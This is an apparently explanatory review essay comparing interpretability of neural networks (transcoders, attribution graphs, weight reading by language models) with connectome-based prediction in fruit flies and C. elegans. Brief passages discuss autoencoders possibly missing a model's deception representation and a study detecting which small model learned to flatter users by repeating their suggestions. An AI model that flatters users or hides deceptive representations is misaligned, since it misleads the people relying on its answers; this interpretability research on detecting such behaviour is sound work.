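A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these pieces. Olah then made 5% of the training data identical copies of one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a feature that recognized this list as a whole and produced the entire answer. A simplified version would add the same amount to each of the first three outputs:

ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

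On the repeated list this correctly equals 1 with one active feature instead of three, so the training penalty on active features favors it. But if x1 drops to 0.9, the real network returns (0.9, 1, 1, …) and the memorized feature returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, …). The network has no special mechanism for the list, so anyone who read the transcoder's features as the network's own would wrongly conclude that the network had memorized it.

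Olah nearly eliminated the problem by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the network does, a technique called Jacobian matching. He calls the results preliminary and doubts that an exact match is desirable in real models, because superposition blurs these responses.

Cross-layer transcoders have more ways to go wrong, since one feature can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a small hand-built network with four binary inputs, a, b, c and d. The network's first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 input combinations, but it had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table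 and wrote the final answer directly. A transcoder trained separately for each layer kept the two steps.

The training penalty explains the shortcut, because it rises much less when an already active feature writes to another layer than when a second feature activates. The same property makes cross-layer graphs easy to read. In a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

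Cross-layer transcoders and separate transcoders can lead to different accounts of the same model. When Gemma-2-2B recited the MIT software license, the cross-layer graph suggested pure memorization. The graph from separate transcoders suggested that general grammar features produced much of the output and memorization corrected it. Suppressing some of those grammar features changed the model's output on both the real license and an invented one, which suggests that they matter. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be right in this case.

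Ameisen and colleagues had measured the mismatch more broadly. They made the same change to the corrected substitute and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably in later layers.

### Features that depend on the data

Chughtai and Bushnaq report that the features a sparse autoencoder finds depend heavily on its training dataset. Paulo and Belrose found that the features are unstable even when the dataset is held fixed.

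An autoencoder has a limited number of features and learns the ones that best reduce its errors on its training dataset. A common pattern may get several features and a rare one none. If the dataset contains few examples of deception, the autoencoder may have no feature for it, even if the model represents deception clearly. The scrambled malware request probably produced so many error terms because it looked little like ordinary text.

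More varied data would help, but it might not be enough. One reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq cites research in which activations mostly reflected features that were easy to compute, common in the data or learned early in training. A network may also compute harder features that have only a small effect on its activations, and a method designed to explain as much of the activations as possible will tend to miss them.

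### Bigger models, mixed results on faithfulness

Researchers have also applied these methods to a wider range of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that processes images and text, though human experts still had to work out the final circuits. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders to study how the reasoning model QwQ-32B differs from its base model. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the slow work of labeling and grouping features, but so far only for one model and a limited set of tasks.

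Some substitutes now match their models' outputs much more often. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the substitute for a model with 600 million parameters chose the same token as the model 98.7% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 50% from 2025, because the prompts were different and the earlier test left out tokens that were easy for the model to predict. A high match rate also does not show that the substitute works the same way as the model, since the transcoder for the four-input network matched perfectly but used the wrong mechanism.

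A better test uses a network whose true features are known. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), transcoders' learned output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders. This supports learning from a layer's input and output together instead of from one set of activations, although 0.709 is well short of full recovery.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is less encouraging. It measures how closely transcoders for Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters) reproduce each layer's response to small input changes. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below the model's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of their score came from features that closely resembled single neurons.

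By this measure, researchers might do better to build graphs from neurons, which come with the model and don't depend on anyone's choice of dataset. But Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features substantially easier to interpret than neurons, even after discarding weak neuron activations to make the neurons more readable.

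## What brain wiring diagrams have and have not predicted

Predictions of neural activity from wiring have been very good for one part of the fruit fly's visual system and poor for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm, which has 302 neurons, became the first animal with a complete connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* recounts that many scientists hailed this connectome as a blueprint for the flow of signals in the worm's brain. A complete connectome of the fruit fly followed in 2024.

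### Motion detection in the fly

A fruit fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, and each one feeds a nearly identical column of neurons in the optic lobe, the visual region behind the eye. For *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues took the wiring of the motion-detecting circuit from partial maps of the optic lobe and repeated it across 721 columns. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 1,513,231 connections.

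To fill in what the connectome leaves out, the researchers assumed that ten synapses between the same two types of neuron are twice as strong as five. They worked out whether each connection excites or inhibits from data on the chemicals neurons release and the receptors they carry. That left 734 unknown numbers: a reaction speed and a resting voltage for each type of neuron, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million.

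The researchers trained the model like an artificial network, without using any recordings of neurons. They adjusted the 734 numbers until the model could estimate the motion in video clips. A small additional network computed the estimate from the simulated neurons' activity. It received only one instant of activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself, and the simulated neurons had to detect it.

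The researchers trained 50 such models and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Many neurons in the visual system respond more strongly either when a spot gets brighter or when it gets darker. Biologists had established this preference for 32 cell types. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30.

The models also correctly predicted that two groups of neurons, T4 and T5, respond to motion in particular directions, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones, and that the neurons feeding them do not. Direction sensitivity requires lopsided inputs from several columns, but those inputs alone were not enough to predict it. Of the 19 cell types that have them, the models predicted direction sensitivity in only 12. The models made errors too. In the best group of models, for example, a cell type called Tm4 responded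 to a flash with a rise in voltage instead of a fall.

### What the fly model needed to know

To find out which information mattered, the researchers built versions of the model with some of it missing.

| Information in the model | Light or dark preference | Sensitivity to direction | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, signs and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring and signs, but random parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
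| Training, signs and which neurons connect, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| Training and which cell types connect, but not which neurons | Poor | Poor | Poor |

A short chain of neurons shows why a model with random parameters can still predict whether a neuron prefers light or dark. Suppose that light excites neuron A, A inhibits B, and B inhibits C. More light then raises A's activity, lowers B's and raises C's, whatever the strengths of the connections, because the direction of each change depends only on the number of inhibitory steps before it. The real circuit has many parallel chains that could have opposite effects on the same neuron, so the signs of the connections don't guarantee its preference, but they evidently have a large influence on it. When the researchers withheld the signs, the models no longer predicted these preferences accurately.

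Detecting direction also depends on timing. In the trained model, a T4 neuron receives fast excitation from the middle of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from one side. An edge arriving from the other side triggers the excitation first, and the neuron responds before the inhibition builds up. If the edge arrives from the inhibitory side, the inhibition starts earlier and cancels much of the excitation. The connectome shows where these inputs attach but not how fast they act, so the model had to learn the speeds in training.

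The fly result therefore depended on more than wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues avoided recordings, but they had to know what the circuit was for, which they knew largely because biologists had studied fly motion vision for years. They also needed a good classification of the neurons. When they merged all the cell types into three broad groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as with random parameters.

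Even with all this information, the 50 trained models disagreed about some neurons. T4c, a subtype of T4, responds to upward motion in real flies. One group of models predicted this correctly, a second predicted downward motion, and a third predicted no preference. The correct group had the lowest average error on the video task, but its error was less than half a percent below that of the downward group (5.297 against 5.316). In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that inhibit T4c, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Recording T4c alone would thus rule out the wrong groups and also settle which of Mi4 and Mi9 prefers light and which prefers dark.

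Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the model did well partly because real neurons connect to few of their possible partners, which leaves fewer ways to perform a task. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. For each network, they trained a second one with the same connections, but it had to learn their strengths itself. The activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When the second network also received rough estimates of the first network's connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 regardless of how many connections existed.

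### Predicting what unrecorded cells do

Most of the fly model's successes reproduced results that biologists already had. Predicting the function of cells that nobody has recorded is a stricter test. Seung (2024) attempted this for three types of optic lobe cell called Dm3 in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*.

Dm3 cells receive their strongest input from Tm1 cells, and there is one Tm1 cell for each facet of the eye. Earlier recordings had shown that a Tm1 cell responds to a spot about one facet wide. For each Dm3 cell, Seung counted the synapses from every Tm1 cell and plotted the counts on a map of the facets. The counts formed an elongated patch, typically about four times as long as wide. The patches of the three Dm3 types pointed along the three main axes of the eye's hexagonal grid.

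If a Dm3 cell simply adds up its inputs, it should therefore respond best to a line or edge at one of three angles, depending on its type. The wiring also suggested that each type inhibits the other two, which would sharpen the preference. From these patterns and the connections between Dm3 and TmY cells, Seung predicted a circuit for recognizing shapes. His prediction also depended on the earlier recordings of Tm1 cells.

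Within a year, Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, tested predictions from the connectome against recordings of the visual responses of 43 cell types. The predictions of preferred angle were accurate, and Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in their review *Connectomes*, count Seung's prediction about Dm3 as verified by these recordings. However, the connectome was surprisingly bad at predicting the size of a cell's receptive field, the part of the visual field to which the cell responds.

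The recordings also cast doubt on the idea that a neuron adds up its inputs in proportion to their number of synapses. A neuron's strongest inputs tended to respond to similar things, and they influenced it more than their share of the synapses would suggest. *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025), which covers more than 90 cell types, reports that direction sensitivity and color preference were also predictable from wiring. But cell types with similar wiring did not reliably have similar responses. Inferring wiring from responses worked better, since cell types that responded alike probably had similar wiring. Someone who finds an unfamiliar neuron in a connectome has to infer its responses from its wiring, which is less reliable.

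Some geometric predictions are more dependable. T4 and T5 neurons receive their inputs on branches that extend to one side. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* (Zhao, Gruntman and colleagues, 2025) explains that this asymmetry makes each neuron's preferred direction of motion predictable.

Kyllmann and Keesey describe further predictions that experiments have confirmed, including some outside vision. A simulation based on the wiring of the fly's nerve cord, roughly its equivalent of a spinal cord, predicted that a little-studied neuron called DNb08 would drive rhythmic leg movements. When researchers activated DNb08 in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, in a different pattern from walking. Another study used the wiring to predict that eight neurons influence the fly's escape circuit, and activating them made the circuit's main neurons more excitable.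 A review of confirmed cases can't show how often such predictions fail, and Kyllmann and Keesey describe the connectome as necessary but rarely sufficient.

### Why the worm did not match its wiring

The worm should be easier to predict, since it has so few neurons and its connectome has been studied the longest. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron at a time, usually every 30 seconds, while recording calcium signals that reveal activity in the other neurons. Across 113 animals, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, about 6%, activating the first neuron affected the second reliably enough to count as a functional connection. The criterion was strict, and the data were inconclusive for many of the other pairs.

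The wiring partly predicted which pairs of neurons were functionally connected. Neurons that shared a synapse were more likely to have a functional connection, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between two neurons grew. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

Since functional connections include indirect routes, synapse counts alone are not a fair prediction of them, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They took the strengths of connections from the connectome and the signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. They then activated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the real ones, using a measure called R²:

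R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average response every time)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after the researchers rescaled its predictions to fit the measurements as closely as possible. Pairs with large predicted responses still tended to have larger measured ones, but the simulation missed some large responses almost entirely.

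Wrong connection strengths or signs could have caused the mismatch. The neuron AFD, for example, has the chemical machinery to inhibit its neighbor AIY but excites it by another chemical route. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor, so in this kind of simulation, at least, adjusting the known connections was not enough to reproduce the measurements.

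Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which of the worm's neurons tend to be active together in recordings made without stimulation. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the measured effects did best.

These experiments have weaknesses. The worms were immobilized, and the genetic changes that made the measurements possible also made them less active than normal. Responses varied from trial to trial and animal to animal, sometimes switching between excitation and inhibition, and a single fixed diagram can't account for that. The simulation's assumptions may also be wrong. But some directly wired pairs had no functional connection, and that mismatch doesn't depend on any simulation.

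### Signals that bypass the synapses

This is partly because worm neurons also communicate without synapses. They release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. A wiring diagram does not include these signals.

Randi and colleagues repeated their measurements in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other chemical messengers. Activity matched the wiring better in these mutants than in normal worms, but still poorly. If these signals were the only thing missing from the simulation, removing them should have improved the match more.

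Some neurons, however, depend heavily on signals that bypass synapses. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron called URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The researchers also found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely without synapses. Some neuropeptide signals took effect in less than a second, although biologists usually think of neuropeptides as slow influences on a neuron's general state.

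*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps where neuropeptide signals could travel. It draws a link from one neuron to another if the first produces a neuropeptide and the second has a receptor for it and is close enough to receive it. Even under cautious assumptions about distance, the map contains 34% of all possible links, compared with 2.5% for synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs linked by neuropeptides also share a chemical synapse. One type of neuron, CAN, has no chemical synapses but has many neuropeptide links in both directions.

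The map shows possible signals, most of which nobody has measured. It is as static as the wiring diagram, because it comes from anatomy, gene expression and tests of which peptides activate which receptors. Some of the worm's unexpected activity therefore reflects structure missing from the wiring diagram, and is not evidence that structure can't predict activity. This problem does not arise with an artificial network, because its weight file is complete.

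### A model that fails with the wrong wiring

Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, which made the 2023 measurements, has since found a better way to use the worm's connectome. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint by Matthew Creamer and colleagues, describes a model that allows connections only where the connectome has them. The researchers fitted the model to part of the 2023 recordings and used it to infer the rest.

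According to The Transmitter, the model captured responses between neurons that share a synapse and also between neurons that don't. It performed poorly when the researchers scrambled the wiring or removed the wiring constraint, even though an unconstrained model could in principle have learned the true wiring by itself. The pattern of connections evidently contains information that the recordings alone did not supply. Leifer concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

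The earlier simulation also used the true wiring, with fitted strengths and signs, but did poorly, so the improvement probably comes largely from how Creamer and colleagues built and fitted their model. Fitting also carries a risk, because a model limited to synapses could reproduce a neuropeptide's effect through a chain of synapses that doesn't carry it in the real worm. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that the result could be a significant advance, but that researchers can't tell from the model where the causality comes from. He suggests testing the model on a well-understood part of the worm, such as its sensory system.

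In a second preprint from the same laboratory, Sophie Dvali and colleagues found that the wiring and the functional connections mostly differ even in their broad organization. They divided the neurons into modules, groups with many connections among themselves, first using synapses and then using functional connections. The two sets of modules didn't match, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has its own fairly separate group of neurons. The best-connected neurons also differed between the two maps, apart from AVEL and AVER, a pair involved in moving backward.

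Both preprints can be right. Suppose neuron A excites B and C equally, B excites D, and C inhibits D with the same strength. Activating A then has no net effect on D, because the two routes cancel:

effect of A on D = (1 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.5) = 0

The four neurons form a close group on the wiring diagram, but A and D are not connected on the map of functional connections. The wiring and its strengths fully explain this, and a model that follows every route will predict it correctly. It would be a mistake, though, to read the functional groups directly from the diagram.

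*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) suggests that in fly larvae, the number and weight of connections govern the gross response, while the exact wiring governs how the network routes its inputs.

### One connectome, many kinds of activity

A network with a single neuron shows why even perfect wiring can leave activity undetermined. Suppose the neuron receives an outside input u and also sends its output back to itself through a connection of weight 0.8. Let x be its activity and let the gain g be how strongly it passes that activity on. The activity settles at the value where

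x = u + 0.8·g·x, which gives x = u / (1 − 0.8·g)

With a gain of 1, the steady response is u / 0.2, or 5 times the input. With a gain of 0.5, it is u / 0.6, or about 1.67 times the input. With a gain of 1.25 or more, the activity grows without limit. The wiring diagram is the same in every case because it includes the 0.8 but not the gain.

One recording is enough to determine the gain, g. If an input of 1 produces a steady activity of 5, then 1 − 0.8·g must equal 0.2, so g is 1.

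Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of this problem for large networks in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. A "teacher" network stands in for a brain, and a "student" network is given the same connections but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as their gains. They adjusted these properties in the student until it reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others.

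After training on only a small number of neurons, a student network with the teacher network's connections predicted the activity of the other neurons well above chance. A student without those connections could not infer that activity. The same approach worked when the teacher's wiring came from real circuits, which control movement in fly larvae and track head direction in adult flies.

The number of recordings required depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality here is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the neurons are doing. If the activity of 1,000 neurons is almost always a mixture of three shared patterns, a few well-placed recordings can reveal how much of each pattern is present. A network of 10,000 neurons with three patterns would need about as many recordings. The theory also estimates which neurons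 are most useful to record.

Knowing the network's task doesn't always remove the ambiguity. According to a summary of a talk about the theory, posted on the neuroscience events website World Wide, the connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of networks that perform a specific task, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can be. For example, all 50 fly models had the same wiring and training task, but their predictions about T4c differed, and comparing them with a recording resolved the difference. Real brains are harder than the theory's test cases. In those cases, the student and teacher differ only in the properties of their neurons, but a biologist's model may also have the wrong equations or lack some of the signals.

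Researchers are combining wiring and recordings to model real circuits. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) modeled 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forward or backward. They allowed connections only where the connectome has them and estimated the signs and strengths of the synapses from 22 sets of recordings. When they fed in the recorded activity of 112 other neurons, the model switched between forward and backward states much as real worms do. They had to leave out two types of neuron, PVC and DVA, that connect strongly to this circuit and have a known role in movement. The connectome showed where these neurons attach, but without recordings of them, Morrison and Young could not estimate their properties.

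## The case for using both, and which lessons from brains carry over

A third view of artificial networks combines evidence from weights and activations, much as Morrison and Young combined wiring and recordings in the worm. The weights limit what a network can do, and the activations show what it does on a given input. If the weights contain no route from one component to another, the first can't affect the second on any input, and no number of recordings could establish that. If there is a route, the size of the effect depends on the input.

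The evidence from brains gives this view limited support, because several of the reasons wiring diagrams fell short don't apply to artificial networks.

### What a weight file contains and a connectome lacks

| What affects activity | In a connectome | In an artificial network's weights and code |
|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Present | Present |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Missing, so researchers infer it from other data | The sign of the weight |
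| Strength of a connection | Synapse counts give a rough guide | The size of the weight |
| How strongly a unit responds to its total input | Missing | The nonlinear function in the code |
| Timing | Missing | The order of steps in the code |
| Signals that bypass the connections | Missing | None exist |
| Change over time | A snapshot of one animal | The weights stay fixed after training |

Kyllmann and Keesey point out other omissions, including electrical coupling between neurons and the influence of glia, the non-neuronal cells that help regulate synapses. They also note that even for the worm, researchers have only a handful of connectomes, so they know little about how wiring differs between individuals. This problem doesn't arise with copies of a weight file, which are identical.

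Weights and architecture together fully specify a network's behavior over all possible inputs (Atkinson, 2024, *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*). This removes the ambiguity caused by missing parameters, such as the gain of the neuron that feeds back on itself. The worm simulation's poor predictions are therefore weak evidence against weight analysis, because the connectome lacked much of what the simulation needed.

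The fly model's success is weak evidence for static analysis, because Lappalainen and colleagues predicted activity by simulating the circuit, which is equivalent to running a forward pass in an artificial network. Seung's analysis of the Dm3 wiring is a closer precedent for static analysis, though it also relied on recordings.

### Many routes, and a task to look for

Some difficulties remain even when nothing is missing, such as signals travelling by many indirect paths. In a transformer's residual stream, a signal can pass through each attention or MLP part or skip it. A 24-layer model has 48 such parts, so there are 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) routes from a token's starting vector to its output, even without counting movement between tokens. The effects of different routes can cancel, as they did in the four-neuron example, so a strong direct connection may have little overall effect.

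It also helps to know what a system is for, as the fly researchers did. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how researchers studied a microprocessor, the MOS 6502, as if it were a brain. They had the complete wiring of its transistors and no measurement noise. They applied standard neuroscience methods, such as disabling parts to see what failed and measuring what each part responded to. These methods did not recover the chip's main units, such as those that do arithmetic and decode instructions. An engineer who knows that the chip executes instructions would at least know to look for a decoder.

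The chip study is a warning for the third view too, because the researchers had data on both wiring and activity. Having both kinds of data doesn't help much without a good idea of how to combine them.

### One attention head, two opposite effects

The strength of a route can also depend on the network's current state. Attention shows this most clearly. A head turns its scores into shares of attention that are positive and add up to 1:

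share of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Suppose two earlier tokens have vectors b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), and the query-key product W_QK leaves vectors unchanged. If the current token's vector is (2, 0), the scores are (2, 0). Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the shares are 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88 and 1/8.39 ≈ 0.12. If the current token's vector is (0, 2) instead, the scores are (0, 2) and the shares swap. The trained parameters are the same in both cases. Researchers often call these shares "attention weights", but they are activations, because the network computes them again for every input.

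Now suppose that attending fully to the first token would raise the score of some next word by 5, and attending fully to the second would lower it by 5. The head's effect on that word is

0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 5 = 3.8 in the first case

0.12 × 5 − 0.88 × 5 = −3.8 in the second case

So the same head promotes the word on one input and suppresses it on another. We can't tell from the weights alone which will happen, but we can establish that with these two tokens the effect lies between −5 and 5, whatever the current token is. Recording the first case would give us its exact effect, but we might wrongly conclude that the head always promotes the word.

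Other parts of a network behave similarly. A ReLU neuron blocks a route whenever its output is zero. The rescaling step in a transformer divides a vector by its overall size, so one signal's influence depends on how large the others are. This resembles the changing gain of a biological neuron, except that we know the network's rule exactly and need only an input to apply it.

### Comparing with chance

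Some researchers are borrowing methods from neuroscience as well as lessons. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) applies two kinds of brain map to attention heads. In brain imaging, structural maps show the physical connections between regions, and functional maps show which regions' activity rises and falls together. *A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 workshop paper, adds effective connectivity, which describes how one part influences another. Of the three, this is closest to what the worm experiments measured by activating single neurons. In a transformer, structural connectivity corresponds to weights, functional connectivity to correlations between activations, and effective connectivity to the results of interventions.

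Neuroscientists summarize such maps with statistics. One measures whether hubs, the parts with the most connections, tend to connect to one another. The result means little without a null model, which is a random network that shares the real one's basic properties. Suppose a map has 100 connections. If we shuffle them at random but keep each part's total, the expected number of connections between two parts is roughly

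(connections of the first × connections of the second) / (2 × 100)

This is 0.5 for two hubs with 10 connections each and 0.02 for two parts with 2 connections each. The hubs are therefore 25 times as likely to be connected by chance, so a group of connected hubs is interesting only if it has more connections between hubs than chance would produce.

A null model for a transformer also has to keep the order of the layers. Signals only travel forward through them, so even an untrained transformer could look specially organized when compared with networks without this order. Heap and colleagues used transformers with random weights as a similar baseline.

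*A Path Already Walked* warns that researchers have too many ways to get the answer they want. The result can change with what they count as a part, how strong a connection must be to appear on the map, whether they ignore its sign or direction, which prompts they use, and which null model they compare with. The paper suggests starting with a narrow test that uses attention heads as the parts and measured effects of interventions as the connections. A statistic would pass only if it differed from the null model and predicted new interventions better than a simple count of components. The paper reports no experiments on transformers, so its proposals are untested.

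### Language models that read weights

Whether anyone can use a complete description without running it is partly an empirical question, which two papers from November 2026 tested with language models. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to work out what they did, repair them or write new ones. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, but trained most of the networks anew, made more attempts at most tasks and wrote the grading rules in advance. Kundu also included ten untrained networks as a control, and Claude recognized all ten as untrained.

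| Task | What the model could use | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the video game a network plays | Weights as text | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games (14 of 20 attempts) |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | Weights as text | 3 of 3 shapes | 2 of 3 shapes (9 of 15 attempts) |
| Name the language a small text model learned | Weights and Python | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
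| Find the same models' copying heads | Weights and Python | Exact in all 3 models | Included the main head in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Repair a control network that always fails | Weights as text and one recorded failure | 100% success after repair | 99.9–100% success after each of 5 repairs |
| Tell which of two models flatters the user | Weights and Python | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Same, with attention patterns | Weights, Python and limited runs | 3 of 3 pairs | 3 of 3 pairs |

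Most rows involve different networks or different information, so the table doesn't rank the two models.

The game results depended heavily on knowing what the inputs meant. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) points out that the inputs in the original study had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects" and corresponded to squares on a grid. A person can recognize most of the games from a simple heat map of the first layer's weights. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion parameters, running on a laptop, also succeeded on one of the examples that allowed no tools.

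Kundu's game networks instead received the 128 unlabeled bytes of an Atari console's memory. Claude correctly found the bytes with the largest weights. For Pong and Breakout, it then worked out what those bytes stood for by recalling published maps of the console's memory. It recalled no matching map for Ms. Pac-Man and failed on that game every time.

Claude was generally poor at inferring what data a network had learned from. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts at the language task, although the models had learned English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters. For the Python model, it measured an unusually large effective vocabulary but explained this away. In another test, Kundu disguised simple control networks by adding unused inputs and outputs. Claude identified the task in all 7 answers where it noticed this padding and in none of the 21 where it didn't.

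It did much better at finding structure. Kundu removed the parts of the text models that link tokens to vectors, so Claude couldn't feed them text. Claude multiplied the attention matrices together, much as Elhage and colleagues had done, and looked for pairs of heads that could complete repeated sequences. In every attempt, each head it named scored higher on a later test of copying than every head it left out. But it never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer.

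Ahmed found a similar split between structure and meaning in image classifiers. Claude examined the weights of a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs and estimated that the red and green values of the images had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95. The true figure was 0.932, but Claude then guessed the wrong dataset. Its attempts to follow signals through the middle layers were less reliable. It once sampled 10 of 78 hidden units and concluded that evidence about the class was strongest at the top of the image, but the evidence across all 78 units peaked in the second of four rows.

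### A weight edit that came from watching the model

In Takehi and colleagues' most widely discussed result, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. This raised the model's score on a set of math problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Besides reading the weights, Astra could write programs and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, notes that only three of the original experiments used raw weights without code or new runs, all on networks with at most 172,000 weights.

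Those runs revealed that Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra made pairs of short texts, with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction v associated with looping. It then subtracted this direction from parts of two MLP layers. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, a technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. If W is the layer's output matrix, a is the list of activations entering it and c sets how much each activation contributes, then

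(W − v·cᵀ)·a = W·a − (c·a)·v

The left side changes the weights, while the right side keeps them fixed and subtracts a multiple of v that depends on the current activations from the layer's output. These are the same operation, so editing the weights doesn't prove that the understanding behind the edit came from the weights.

Claude fixed the same problem differently. Using 50 batches of practice problems, it made the word "Wait" less likely, the end of the model's reasoning more likely, and the choice of words more random. Together, these changes raised Qwen's score from 6.7% to 58.1%, while randomness alone raised it to only 20.9%. Every answer that the original Qwen finished was correct, but 93.3% of its answers ran out of space. Both edits therefore helped Qwen finish its answers without teaching it any math. Neither Astra nor Claude could improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely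 loops.

### What reading misses and what running misses

The strongest results needed some observation of the network, but static analysis can still establish general properties. One of Kundu's control networks had to drive a car up a hill that was too steep to climb without first rocking back and forth. Claude saw from the output weights that the network would always choose "push right". It also worked out from the simulator's code that the engine was weaker than gravity, so pushing right could never be enough. These two facts explain every failure, which a recording of a single failed attempt could not do.

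Claude's repairs relied less on understanding the network. All five added a standard rule, "push in the direction the car is moving", and four of them switched off the trained units altogether. Those four also made the car roll left at the start, which Claude described as a good opening. In 1 of 1,024 test runs, the car rolled into the left wall and ran out of time.

Claude missed this flaw when reading the network, but someone running the network could miss it too, because they see only how it behaves on the inputs they choose. The flaw affects 1 in 1,024 inputs, so a person who ran 100 random tests would have about a 91% chance of missing it.

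A few test runs can still reveal mistakes that are obvious when the network runs. Kundu asked Claude to write a network for Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing above a line as quickly as possible. Scores closer to zero are better. Without any test runs, the network's median score was −283. With five batches of runs, Claude discovered that the network was pushing the wrong way, and the score rose to −85. On Breakout, Claude found an error during its last permitted batch and submitted a correction it couldn't test. The corrected network never served the ball and scored zero in all 100 games.

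More runs don't always improve a network. Claude wrote a network with 1.48 million weights that plays Go on a small board, without ever running it during the writing. The network won 85% to 94% of its games against three weak opponents. Versions that Claude refined with up to 50 batches of practice games were not reliably better.

The flattery task makes the best case for combining the two kinds of evidence. Kundu trained three pairs of small language models on questions in which the user suggests an answer. In each pair, one model learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat the user's suggestion. Claude found from the weights that some late heads in one model copied answer labels, such as "A" or "3", much more strongly than those in the other. It correctly identified that model as the one that repeats suggestions in all six attempts, with an average confidence of 72%.

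But the weights didn't show which heads attend to the user's suggestion. When Claude could also record attention patterns on its own prompts, it chose correctly again, with 87% confidence, and named different heads. Kundu checked the named heads on 200 new prompts. A head passed if its attention to the suggestion was at least twice as high in the flattering model, and at least 0.10 higher. All six answers based on attention patterns passed, and none of the six based on weights did.

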